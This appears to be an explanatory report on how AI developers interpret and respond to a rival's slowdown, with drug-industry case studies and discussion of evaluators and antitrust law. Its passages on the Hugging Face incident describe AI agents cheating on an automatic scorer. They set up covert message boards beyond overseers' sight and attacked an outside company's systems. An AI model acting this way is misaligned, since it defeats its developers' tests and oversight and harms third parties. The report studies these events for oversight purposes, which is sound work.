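Anthropic could gain much more from legislation. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block companies from training or deploying models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on general sale in November, and rules that slowed everyone down could help it keep its lead. Critics have long accused it of seeking such rules for its own benefit, and UA.News reports that they found new support for the accusation in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked.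 One of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the draft. The economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the accusation, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is following the debate over AI and distrusts the industry.

The details of Amodei's proposals also don't fit the accusation well. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would do the most harm to companies whose research relies most on their own AI, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, so Anthropic would face more rules than under a single national standard. The proposals could still help the company on balance if it expects to comply more easily than its competitors.

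The delay came at a politically favourable time. Lotz points out that control in Washington is about to change and that calls for restrictions are growing. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year. If the delay helped to win the laws Anthropic wants, it might gain Anthropic far more than it lost by waiting. A rival that knows this should treat the delay as weaker evidence of danger, even if it thinks Amodei is sincere.

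### The first responses

OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's essay only a few hours after Amodei's, so they can hardly have written it in reply. Its main idea was also already public, because Mills had quoted Altman praising a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development across the industry.

The essay proposes limits on how far AI can surpass people, which the industry could relax as safety methods improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first threshold would test mainly whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It promised to publish its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Pachocki admits that developers calculate the score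 differently, which makes comparison hard. UA.News adds that OpenAI does not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI did not match the delay. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and arguing for shared standards so that progress could continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". That disadvantage gives a developer reason to want common rules, and to avoid joining a competitor's delay until they exist.

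Coverage of the first few days contains no public response to the delay from Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, though one may have gone unnoticed. Google released Neon 12 days before the announcement, so the launch can't have been a reply. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, had said that society must not be handed over to AI, but he was reacting to reports about the Riemann hypothesis. Musk had already agreed in September that developers should slow down.

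Critics focused on what Amodei left unexplained. He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. thezvi also wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would help rivals interpret the delay. They could infer from a yes that Amodei fears the technology and keeps going mainly because others do, or from a no that he thinks the danger is manageable at a slower pace.

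Parekh is more hopeful, and suggests that while governments aren't forcing the industry to slow down, insiders' worries may be the next best way to slow it. Nobody could test that idea within a few days, because a developer that postponed a run in early December might not disclose it for months, and one that brought a run forward would probably never mention it. Anthropic is due to either begin pretraining or extend the delay in January.

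## How drug makers react when a rival halts a trial

AI developers have slowed down only a few times, and outsiders can seldom tell how rivals responded. The drug industry has a much longer record. Several companies often test drugs that act on the same molecule in the body, and they usually announce when they abandon one, so researchers can count how often a company gives up its own drug after a competitor's fails. Like an AI developer watching a leader slow down, the company has to decide whether the fault is likely to affect its own product.

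### Counting what competitors do

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) follows 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, taken from Cortellis, a commercial database built from company announcements, patents and trial registries. A project is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested for two diseases counts twice. All the projects had reached phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works and is safe in patients. Only about 16% of drugs that start phase II win approval in the United States, so companies at this stage have good reason to look for further evidence.

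Krieger sorted competitors' failures by whether the failed project shared a disease, a biological target, or both with a company's own project. Drugs with the same target act on the same molecule in the same way, for example by blocking a particular protein. He then measured whether companies were more likely to drop their own projects in the two quarters after news of a failure.

Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time because each company got bad results of its own. To separate this from learning from a rival's failure, Krieger compared projects for the same disease that had spent equally long in phase II, with and without recent news of a competitor's failure. Companies were no more likely than usual to stop a project in the nine months before the news. When he looked only at younger projects, most of which had probably not finished their first phase II trial, he found much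 the same response to failures by the closest competitors.

| What the failed project had in common | Projects affected at least once | Change in the rate of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and target | About 10% | Up 109% |
| Target only | 43% | Up 17% |
| Disease only | 95% | No significant change |

The 17% figure is less certain than the 109% figure because it was not statistically significant in several of the samples of younger projects. For all same-target failures combined, the paper reports a 23% increase, although its coefficient works out to about 31%.

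When Krieger pooled every kind of failure, he found no significant response, because failures that shared only a disease greatly outnumbered the rest. Someone who pooled AI developers' reactions to every slowdown, whatever its cause, could likewise wrongly conclude that developers ignore one another.

Even the largest effect left most projects running. Companies stopped an average of 1.2% of projects each quarter. A 109% increase would raise that rate to about 2.5%, leaving roughly 95 of every 100 projects running after six months. Krieger estimated that without any learning from same-target failures, companies would have ended 129 fewer projects, or about 5% of the total, and run trials for another 1,683 project-quarters. He valued the difference at more than $2 billion.

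Some companies never announce that they have stopped a project. When Krieger also counted projects with no further sign of activity as stopped, the quarterly rate of stopped projects rose to 4%, but the pattern of responses was very similar.

His figures cover both drugs that didn't work and drugs that caused harm. A company that learns a drug target is useless saves money by stopping, even if it cares nothing about patients. The study is therefore better evidence that companies learn from competitors' failures than that they will give up profits to protect other people.

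### When the news matters most

A competitor's failure also leaves a larger market for the remaining companies, which tempts them to press on, as the leader's slowdown did in the earlier AI example. Krieger found this in diseases that few companies were working on, where companies became less likely to stop after a competitor with a different target failed. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so the temptation is probably stronger for them than for a typical drug maker. But the number of competitors made less difference when the failed drug shared a company's target.

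Companies also paid less attention to rivals' results once they had more of their own. Those with drugs in phase III, the large final trials, showed no detectable response when rivals' drugs failed in phase II. An AI developer that has tested its own model heavily might likewise discount a competitor's warning. That would be justified only if its tests could have found the problem behind the warning.

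Occasionally a company says that a competitor's failure changed its mind. In 2018 Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition, also citing the new evidence about IDO. No AI developer has published as clear an explanation for postponing a training run.

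### Pfizer stops torcetrapib

Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib blocked CETP, a protein that helps move cholesterol from HDL (so-called good cholesterol) to LDL (the bad kind). Pfizer hoped that raising HDL would prevent heart attacks, and tested the drug in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug that Pfizer sold as Lipitor, and one of two groups also took torcetrapib.

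An independent board of experts reviewed the deaths every month, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). On 1 December 2006 it counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other group. The trial's rules, set in advance, called for action if the difference in deaths was large enough that it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer ended the drug's development the next day. In the final analysis, patients on torcetrapib had a 58% higher risk of death and a 25% higher risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

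Pfizer gave up a potential blockbuster that it had planned to submit for approval in late 2007. The halt was a costly signal of the kind Spence described, because a company that had found no danger would hardly have made it. It was also hard to fake. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) notes that nobody at Pfizer had seen the data before 2 December, and that a month earlier the board had found no reason to stop. Pfizer was still promoting the drug's benefits on 30 November. Competitors also had the death counts, so they could judge how serious the problem was without inferring it from what Pfizer gave up. They still needed to know whether any drug that blocked CETP would kill patients.

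### Why Merck, Roche and Lilly continued

Pfizer's competitors hesitated at first. About a week after Pfizer's announcement, Merck confirmed at an investors' meeting that it was also developing a CETP drug, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Staying the Course* (2006). Peter Kim, the head of Merck's research laboratories, said that the doubts about such drugs "have been reinforced". Pink Sheet's *Merck To Await Additional Torcetrapib Data Before Advancing CETP Agent* (2006) reports that Merck decided to wait for more of Pfizer's data before moving its drug forward. Roche and Eli Lilly also slowed their programmes to watch for side effects, according to Medical Xpress' *Lessons from $800-million drug flop may lead to a new genre* (2012).

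Rivals whose drugs also targeted CETP came to argue that the harm was specific to Pfizer's drug, torcetrapib. According to BioCentury's *CETP strike two*, they said that torcetrapib had faults of its own and that their drugs attached to CETP differently. Two drugs that share a target may have different off-target effects, which are effects on parts of the body besides the intended target.

Torcetrapib had raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by an average of 5.4 millimetres of mercury. It had also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The best evidence that the rise in blood pressure was an off-target effect came from rats. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review article, explains that the drug also raised blood pressure in rats, which don't produce CETP. Blocking CETP therefore couldn't have caused the rise in rats, and a different CETP-blocking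 drug might avoid it in people.

Trials of the other drugs supported this. Merck's anacetrapib had no effect on blood pressure in an eight-week trial in 2006. Researchers also did not find torcetrapib's off-target effects in DEFINE, a later anacetrapib trial with 1,623 patients, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*. Roche's dalcetrapib didn't raise blood pressure either. *Drug Discovery Using Chemical Systems Biology* used computer models to predict how the Pfizer, Merck and Roche drugs would attach to receptors that help control blood pressure, and found clear differences. This evidence was weaker because the researchers did not measure the binding in patients.

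None of this established why Pfizer's patients had died. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Some of the extra deaths were from causes unrelated to the heart. A later analysis found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients with larger drops in potassium, which would fit a hormonal effect. But the researchers looked for this pattern after the trial had ended, and they couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

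The early trials of rival drugs were also too short or too small to settle the matter. FDAnews' *Pharma Blog Watch* (2006) quotes a commentator who noted that Merck's first clean result covered only two months, whereas Pfizer's board had seen no problem until patients had taken the drug for 18 to 20 months. DEFINE was larger, with two groups of about 800 patients, but deaths were rare even in Pfizer's trial. At the death rates in that trial, groups of this size would have had about nine deaths with the drug and five or six without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

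Merck reviewed the data from Pfizer's large torcetrapib trial and then decided to go ahead with its own drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's CETP Inhibitor Anacetrapib Will Enter Phase III In 2008*. Roche started a trial planned for 15,000 patients. By then both companies had evidence that their drugs lacked torcetrapib's most visible side effects, but only trials of roughly that size could show whether the drugs also lacked its effect on deaths.

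Better proof that the leader's product is dangerous does little to stop a rival that thinks its own product is different. In the earlier AI example, the rival thought it had a 50% chance of sharing the leader's hazard. Pressing on after the convincing slowdown was worth −4 to it, so it stopped. At a 10% chance, pressing on would have been worth 40, even if the rival had been certain of the leader's hazard.

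### How the later trials ended

| Company and drug | Result of the main trial | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, torcetrapib | More deaths and heart problems | Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006 |
| Roche, dalcetrapib | No meaningful benefit | Roche stopped the trial early in 2012 |
| Lilly, evacetrapib | No benefit | Lilly's trial ended early |
| Merck, anacetrapib | 9% fewer cardiovascular events | Merck decided in 2017 not to seek approval |

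Drug Discovery and Development reported that Roche acted on the advice of its own monitoring board, which had found no "clinically meaningful" benefit. Merck and Lilly again continued, although some analysts had expected Lilly to withdraw, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck, Lilly Vow To Press On With CETP, Despite Dalcetrapib Disaster* (2012).

Lilly's drug did no better. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, found that after a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug had suffered one of the events the trial counted, compared with 12.8% on a placebo. Merck still continued its 30,000-patient trial, as BioPharma Dive reported, and that trial showed the modest benefit in the table. But after consulting outside experts, Merck (2017) concluded that the drug's overall clinical profile did not justify an application.

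The companies were probably right that their drugs didn't share torcetrapib's lethal fault, since none of them ended a trial because of excess deaths. But their drugs differed from torcetrapib less than they had hoped. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, which compared all four drugs, found that Merck's and Lilly's also raised blood pressure, though by less than torcetrapib did.

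Like Pfizer's torcetrapib, Roche's and Lilly's drugs didn't prevent heart attacks. Pfizer's halt was a poor warning of this, because an off-target effect that killed patients could also have hidden a benefit from raising HDL. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that such an effect was unlikely to explain the whole failure. If raising HDL worked as well as its supporters believed, torcetrapib should have prevented many deaths, so the off-target harm would have had to cancel all of that benefit and also cause the extra deaths. By that reasoning, the companies concentrated on the side effects and paid too little attention to whether the treatment worked.

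By stopping, Lilly may have given up a drug that would have helped patients slightly. Its trial ended after a median of 791 days, according to the comparison of the four drugs. Merck's trial ran almost twice as long, and the benefit of its drug began to appear only after the point at which Lilly had stopped. A fifth CETP drug, obicetrapib, is now available on prescription in the European Union to treat abnormal levels of fats in the blood. Nobody would have developed it if every company had taken the deaths in Pfizer's trial as proof against the whole class.

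### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers sell similar products and train them by similar methods, so they most resemble the companies in Krieger's study that were working on the same disease and drug target as the rival that failed. His results suggest that a failure at one developer could strongly influence the others. Competition alone needn't prevent this. Drug makers are also in a hurry, because every year of delay uses up part of a patent, but some still stop their own projects after a rival fails.

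But drug researchers largely agree on which drugs have the same target, whereas AI developers know that they all use reinforcement learning, for example, but not which detail of it made a particular model misbehave. A competitor could blame OpenAI's September incident on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training, much as Merck and Roche blamed torcetrapib. Researchers could check this with something like the experiment in rats, by training a comparable model without the suspected method and seeing whether it still misbehaves. Krieger leaves open how much companies can learn from a failure when a product combines many technologies, and a frontier model is an extreme case.

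AI developers also have few agreed measures of danger. Drug makers all count deaths the same way, so Merck could compare its results directly with Pfizer's 82 and 51 deaths. But OpenAI and Anthropic each define their own risk levels, and Anthropic gave competitors no comparable figure when it postponed its training run in November.

Pfizer's monitoring board held the data, and the threshold for acting was set before anyone knew the result, but OpenAI tested and rated Astra itself. Embedded evaluators would work more like a monitoring board if developers agreed in advance on a result that would stop a training run and let the evaluators watch for it. A halt would then reveal much more about the model and little about whether the company was cautious or had something to gain.

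The most important difference between drug makers and AI companies may be the regulator. Merck had almost nothing to gain from finishing first with a drug that killed patients, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not have approved it. An AI company might earn a great deal from a dangerous model before anything went wrong. The FDA also helped pass the warning on by promising, the day after Pfizer's halt, to work with the other companies developing CETP drugs to find signs of harm as early as possible. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block unsafe models would give AI companies more of the incentive that drug makers have to heed a competitor's failure.

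In a drug trial, the people at risk are known and have agreed to take part, so Pfizer could ask its investigators to tell every patient to stop taking torcetrapib immediately. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible. A company has less reason to stop if nobody is likely to trace the harm back to it.

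AI developers can at least test for a shared fault much faster than drug makers can. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That might take days, whereas Roche's trial took years. But the fault may not appear in tests that differ from the model's real work, and the tests can themselves be dangerous, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

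## Showing rivals the evidence instead of only slowing down

When Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, its competitors could read the death counts from its trial, but an AI developer's rivals usually have to infer the danger from the slowdown itself. If the developer publishes a failed test, a log of an agent's actions or the name of a faulty program, its rivals can check the evidence themselves, even if they distrust its motives.

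Evidence can also separate the rivals that share the hazard from those that don't. In the earlier example, a convincing slowdown left a rival with a 32% risk that its own model had the fault, barely above the 30% at which it should stop. Suppose the leader proves that its model has the fault and publishes the test that exposed it. The test catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A rival that thinks it has a 50% chance of sharing the fault can then run the test. If its model fails, the risk rises to about 95% and it should stop. If its model passes, the risk falls to about 10% and it can carry on. A leader that wants every rival to slow down may therefore prefer to slow down without publishing its evidence.

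### Why silence can look suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. Such a seller can keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers would check. The seller with the best product proves its quality. Buyers then assume that anyone who keeps quiet has something worse, so the seller with the next best product also gains by proving its quality. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers assume that a seller who keeps quiet has the worst product.

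The argument also applies to a leader that wants its rivals to be as cautious as possible. Suppose again that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. If leaders revealed only measurements above 60, rivals would assume that a silent leader had measured 30 on average. A leader that had measured 50 would then do better to reveal it, because that would make rivals more cautious. The same reasoning applies to any lower cutoff, so rivals should end up treating silence as a sign that the leader found almost no danger.

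When a developer slows down without publishing evidence, regulators and customers should conclude that it is hiding something alarming, because a developer usually wants them to think its models are safe. When Anthropic postponed its training run in November without publishing a finding, a regulator could suspect this, while a competitor could suspect that Anthropic had nothing alarming to show. Observers can interpret silence only if they know what the developer wants them to believe, and a company that is selling shares and asking for stricter laws may want different audiences to believe different things.

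### What keeps developers quiet

Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that the leader loses nothing by publishing proof. Suppose instead that publishing hurts the leader as much as a 10-point drop in its rivals' caution. A leader that measured less than 20 will keep quiet, because rivals assume a silent leader measured 10 on average, so proof would raise their caution by less than 10 points. If publishing hurts as much as a 30-point drop, a silent leader could have measured anything up to 60. Above 50 points, no leader publishes.

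Sharing evidence can have serious drawbacks for AI developers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says that some details would help attackers and that others, such as how it trains models and how much computing power it uses, are trade secrets. A developer can safely publish a software flaw once somebody has fixed it, as OpenAI did with the flaw in Brotli. But it may never be willing to publish how it trained a model that turned out to be deceptive, even though its rivals would need those details to know whether they were making the same mistake.

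Outsiders may also not know that a finding exists. Suppose a developer wants to look safe, and outsiders think there is an even chance that it never ran the relevant test. The developer can then hide any result above about 59, because outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a result or has nothing to report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If his allegation is true, OpenAI's competitors probably knew about only some of the incidents.

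Published results can mislead too, because each developer designs its own tests. A developer that wanted to alarm its rivals could run 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and would have a 64% chance of at least one frightening result to publish. Rivals could confirm that the test produced that result and still draw the wrong conclusion. Pfizer's monitoring board avoided this problem because the trial's rules fixed the threshold in advance.

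### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed evidence that OpenAI's competitors have received came from outsiders whom it invited to study the July break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They also interviewed nine researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

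OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those exercises looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined in, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI apparently ran no such check.

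A rival's engineers can act on this by checking whether their own agents share a package store and whether their tests include tasks that nobody can solve. There is also some evidence that rivals face the same hazard. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents had done something similar.

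The investigators checked some of what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But they had to take OpenAI's word that it had not altered the transcripts. They also couldn't question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

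The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

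OpenAI also limited what the investigators could study and publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, which the investigators had not seen or checked. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

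The most serious gap for competitors is that the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs and check whether the planned repairs would work, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Without that information, a rival can fix its package store but can't tell whether its training methods will produce agents that look for another way to communicate. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes.

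Amodei's September essay cited the findings to argue for a slower pace, which is the clearest public use of them by a competitor. The essay doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its own systems because of them. Engineers at other companies may have read the report and fixed the same weakness without announcing it, since a company has little reason to disclose that it had the problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

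Investigators who arrive after an accident are unlikely to find hazards that haven't caused one yet. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would work permanently inside each company, as banking supervisors sometimes do. They would report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He promised them desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express.

Earlier reviewers had worked mostly with what companies gave them. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, for example, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes confirmatory assessments as checks of how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. These checks can expose weak reasoning but are less likely to uncover a hazard that the developer left out.

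Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are stronger than those of METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research, in which the company could redact anything.

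Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic, but its first arrangements were narrower. It named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

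| Organisation | What it will study at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
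| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can keep supporting evidence out of Apollo's reports, so a rival might learn Apollo's conclusion without being able to check it.

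In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose good organisations as evaluators, and he is glad that it let them in at all. But he complains that they don't have the employee-level access that Altman promised. Their projects are short, they can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A rival that wants to know whether OpenAI has slowed down therefore learns little from these evaluators.

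Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree with him. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it, and getting no good answer. Former employees may have grievances, and Mother Jones, which makes similar criticisms, has a parent organisation that has sued OpenAI. But the published limits support much of what they say. OpenAI argues that each evaluator gets the access its study needs. That may be true of these studies, but the access may still be less than Altman promised.

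Evaluators with full access could confirm a slowdown without revealing many secrets. For instance, METR's team could report that Anthropic had not started its postponed run by a certain date, without describing the model's design. Checking that a company had cut back its capability research overall would be harder. AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors would confirm that the customers were real and that the company wasn't training its models on the resulting data. Interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

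OpenAI has also released data on its models' perplexity over time, which thezvi calls an excellent sign. If improvement slowed after a pause, rivals would have some evidence that the pause had mattered. But that evidence would arrive late, and OpenAI calculates the scores itself.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but secrecy makes it harder for its evaluators to compare what they find and notice a fault that both companies share. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Without such secrecy, companies would be less willing to admit evaluators.

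### Testing and sharing between competitors

Developers can also let competitors test their models directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other access to their models for safety testing. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) describes the aim as finding blind spots in each company's own tests. Anthropic reported that every model it examined from either company, except OpenAI's o3, sometimes flattered users or encouraged their mistaken beliefs. This is unusually direct evidence of a shared fault, because one team ran the same tests on both companies' models.

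The companies tested models that were already public, so they learned little about each other's unreleased work. They also had to give a competitor access to their models, and the competitor could learn from a model's strengths as well as its faults. A neutral organisation could run the same tests on every company's unreleased models and tell each company only how its own model did and how many others failed. A company that slowed down could then learn whether other companies' models had the same problem.

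The Frontier Model Forum offers a more private channel. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer might tell a few competitors about a hazard that it would not describe in public. But outsiders can't see whether anyone does so, and xAI and the Chinese developers were not members when the agreement was announced.

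The American government could also pass evidence of danger between developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order that gives officials 30 days to review powerful models and creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. An official who had seen the same fault in two companies' models could warn a third company without naming either. It is unclear whether officials will do this, since the order was designed mainly to let the government see powerful models before the public does.

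### What the White House accord requires

The accord of 29 September calls for four layers of oversight at each company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

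Under these arrangements, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. None of the four layers involves telling other developers about a hazard. The companies also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Those meetings could eventually produce common tests, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that for now the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor. Two companies could therefore both satisfy their auditors with results that can't be compared.

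| Instrument | Could it reveal a hazard the developer found? | Could it prove that a slowdown is real? | Could it show that rivals share the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation after an incident | Yes, within the agreed scope | Not usually | Partly, if rivals check for the same weaknesses |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes, if METR examines training records | Not while its work stays separate |
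| OpenAI's first four projects | Partly | No | Only if rivals can repeat the tests |
| Tests of each other's models | Only if the tests happen to find it | No | Yes, for the models tested |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, but only to members | Unlikely | Possibly, if members compare results |
| White House accord | Mainly to the company's own board | No | Not without common tests |

### What competition law allows

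American competition law makes it easier for rivals to share safety findings than to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether they did any good. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output, because customers would have to wait for better products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

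Good intentions may not be a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that their danger is far greater and their agreement is temporary, but they would be taking a considerable risk.

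Sharing technical findings is legally safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. A failed safety test is similarly technical, but the start date of a training run is closer to a business plan. So a developer may find it legally easier to show competitors privately that a hazard exists than to show them that it has slowed down. It could reduce the legal risk of showing a slowdown by publishing the start date or letting an outside evaluator confirm it.

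The two agencies now offer little general guidance. They published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions. A group of developers that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

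Competitors are also allowed to reach the same decision separately. If OpenAI published a failed test and Google postponed a training run after its own model also failed, Google would be acting on its own evidence and would not need an agreement. It is less clear that a chief executive could legally make a public offer to delay training if others did the same. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to tell its main competitor how they could end a price war. Developers can more safely join in asking Congress for a limit on all developers, because American law generally protects joint lobbying.
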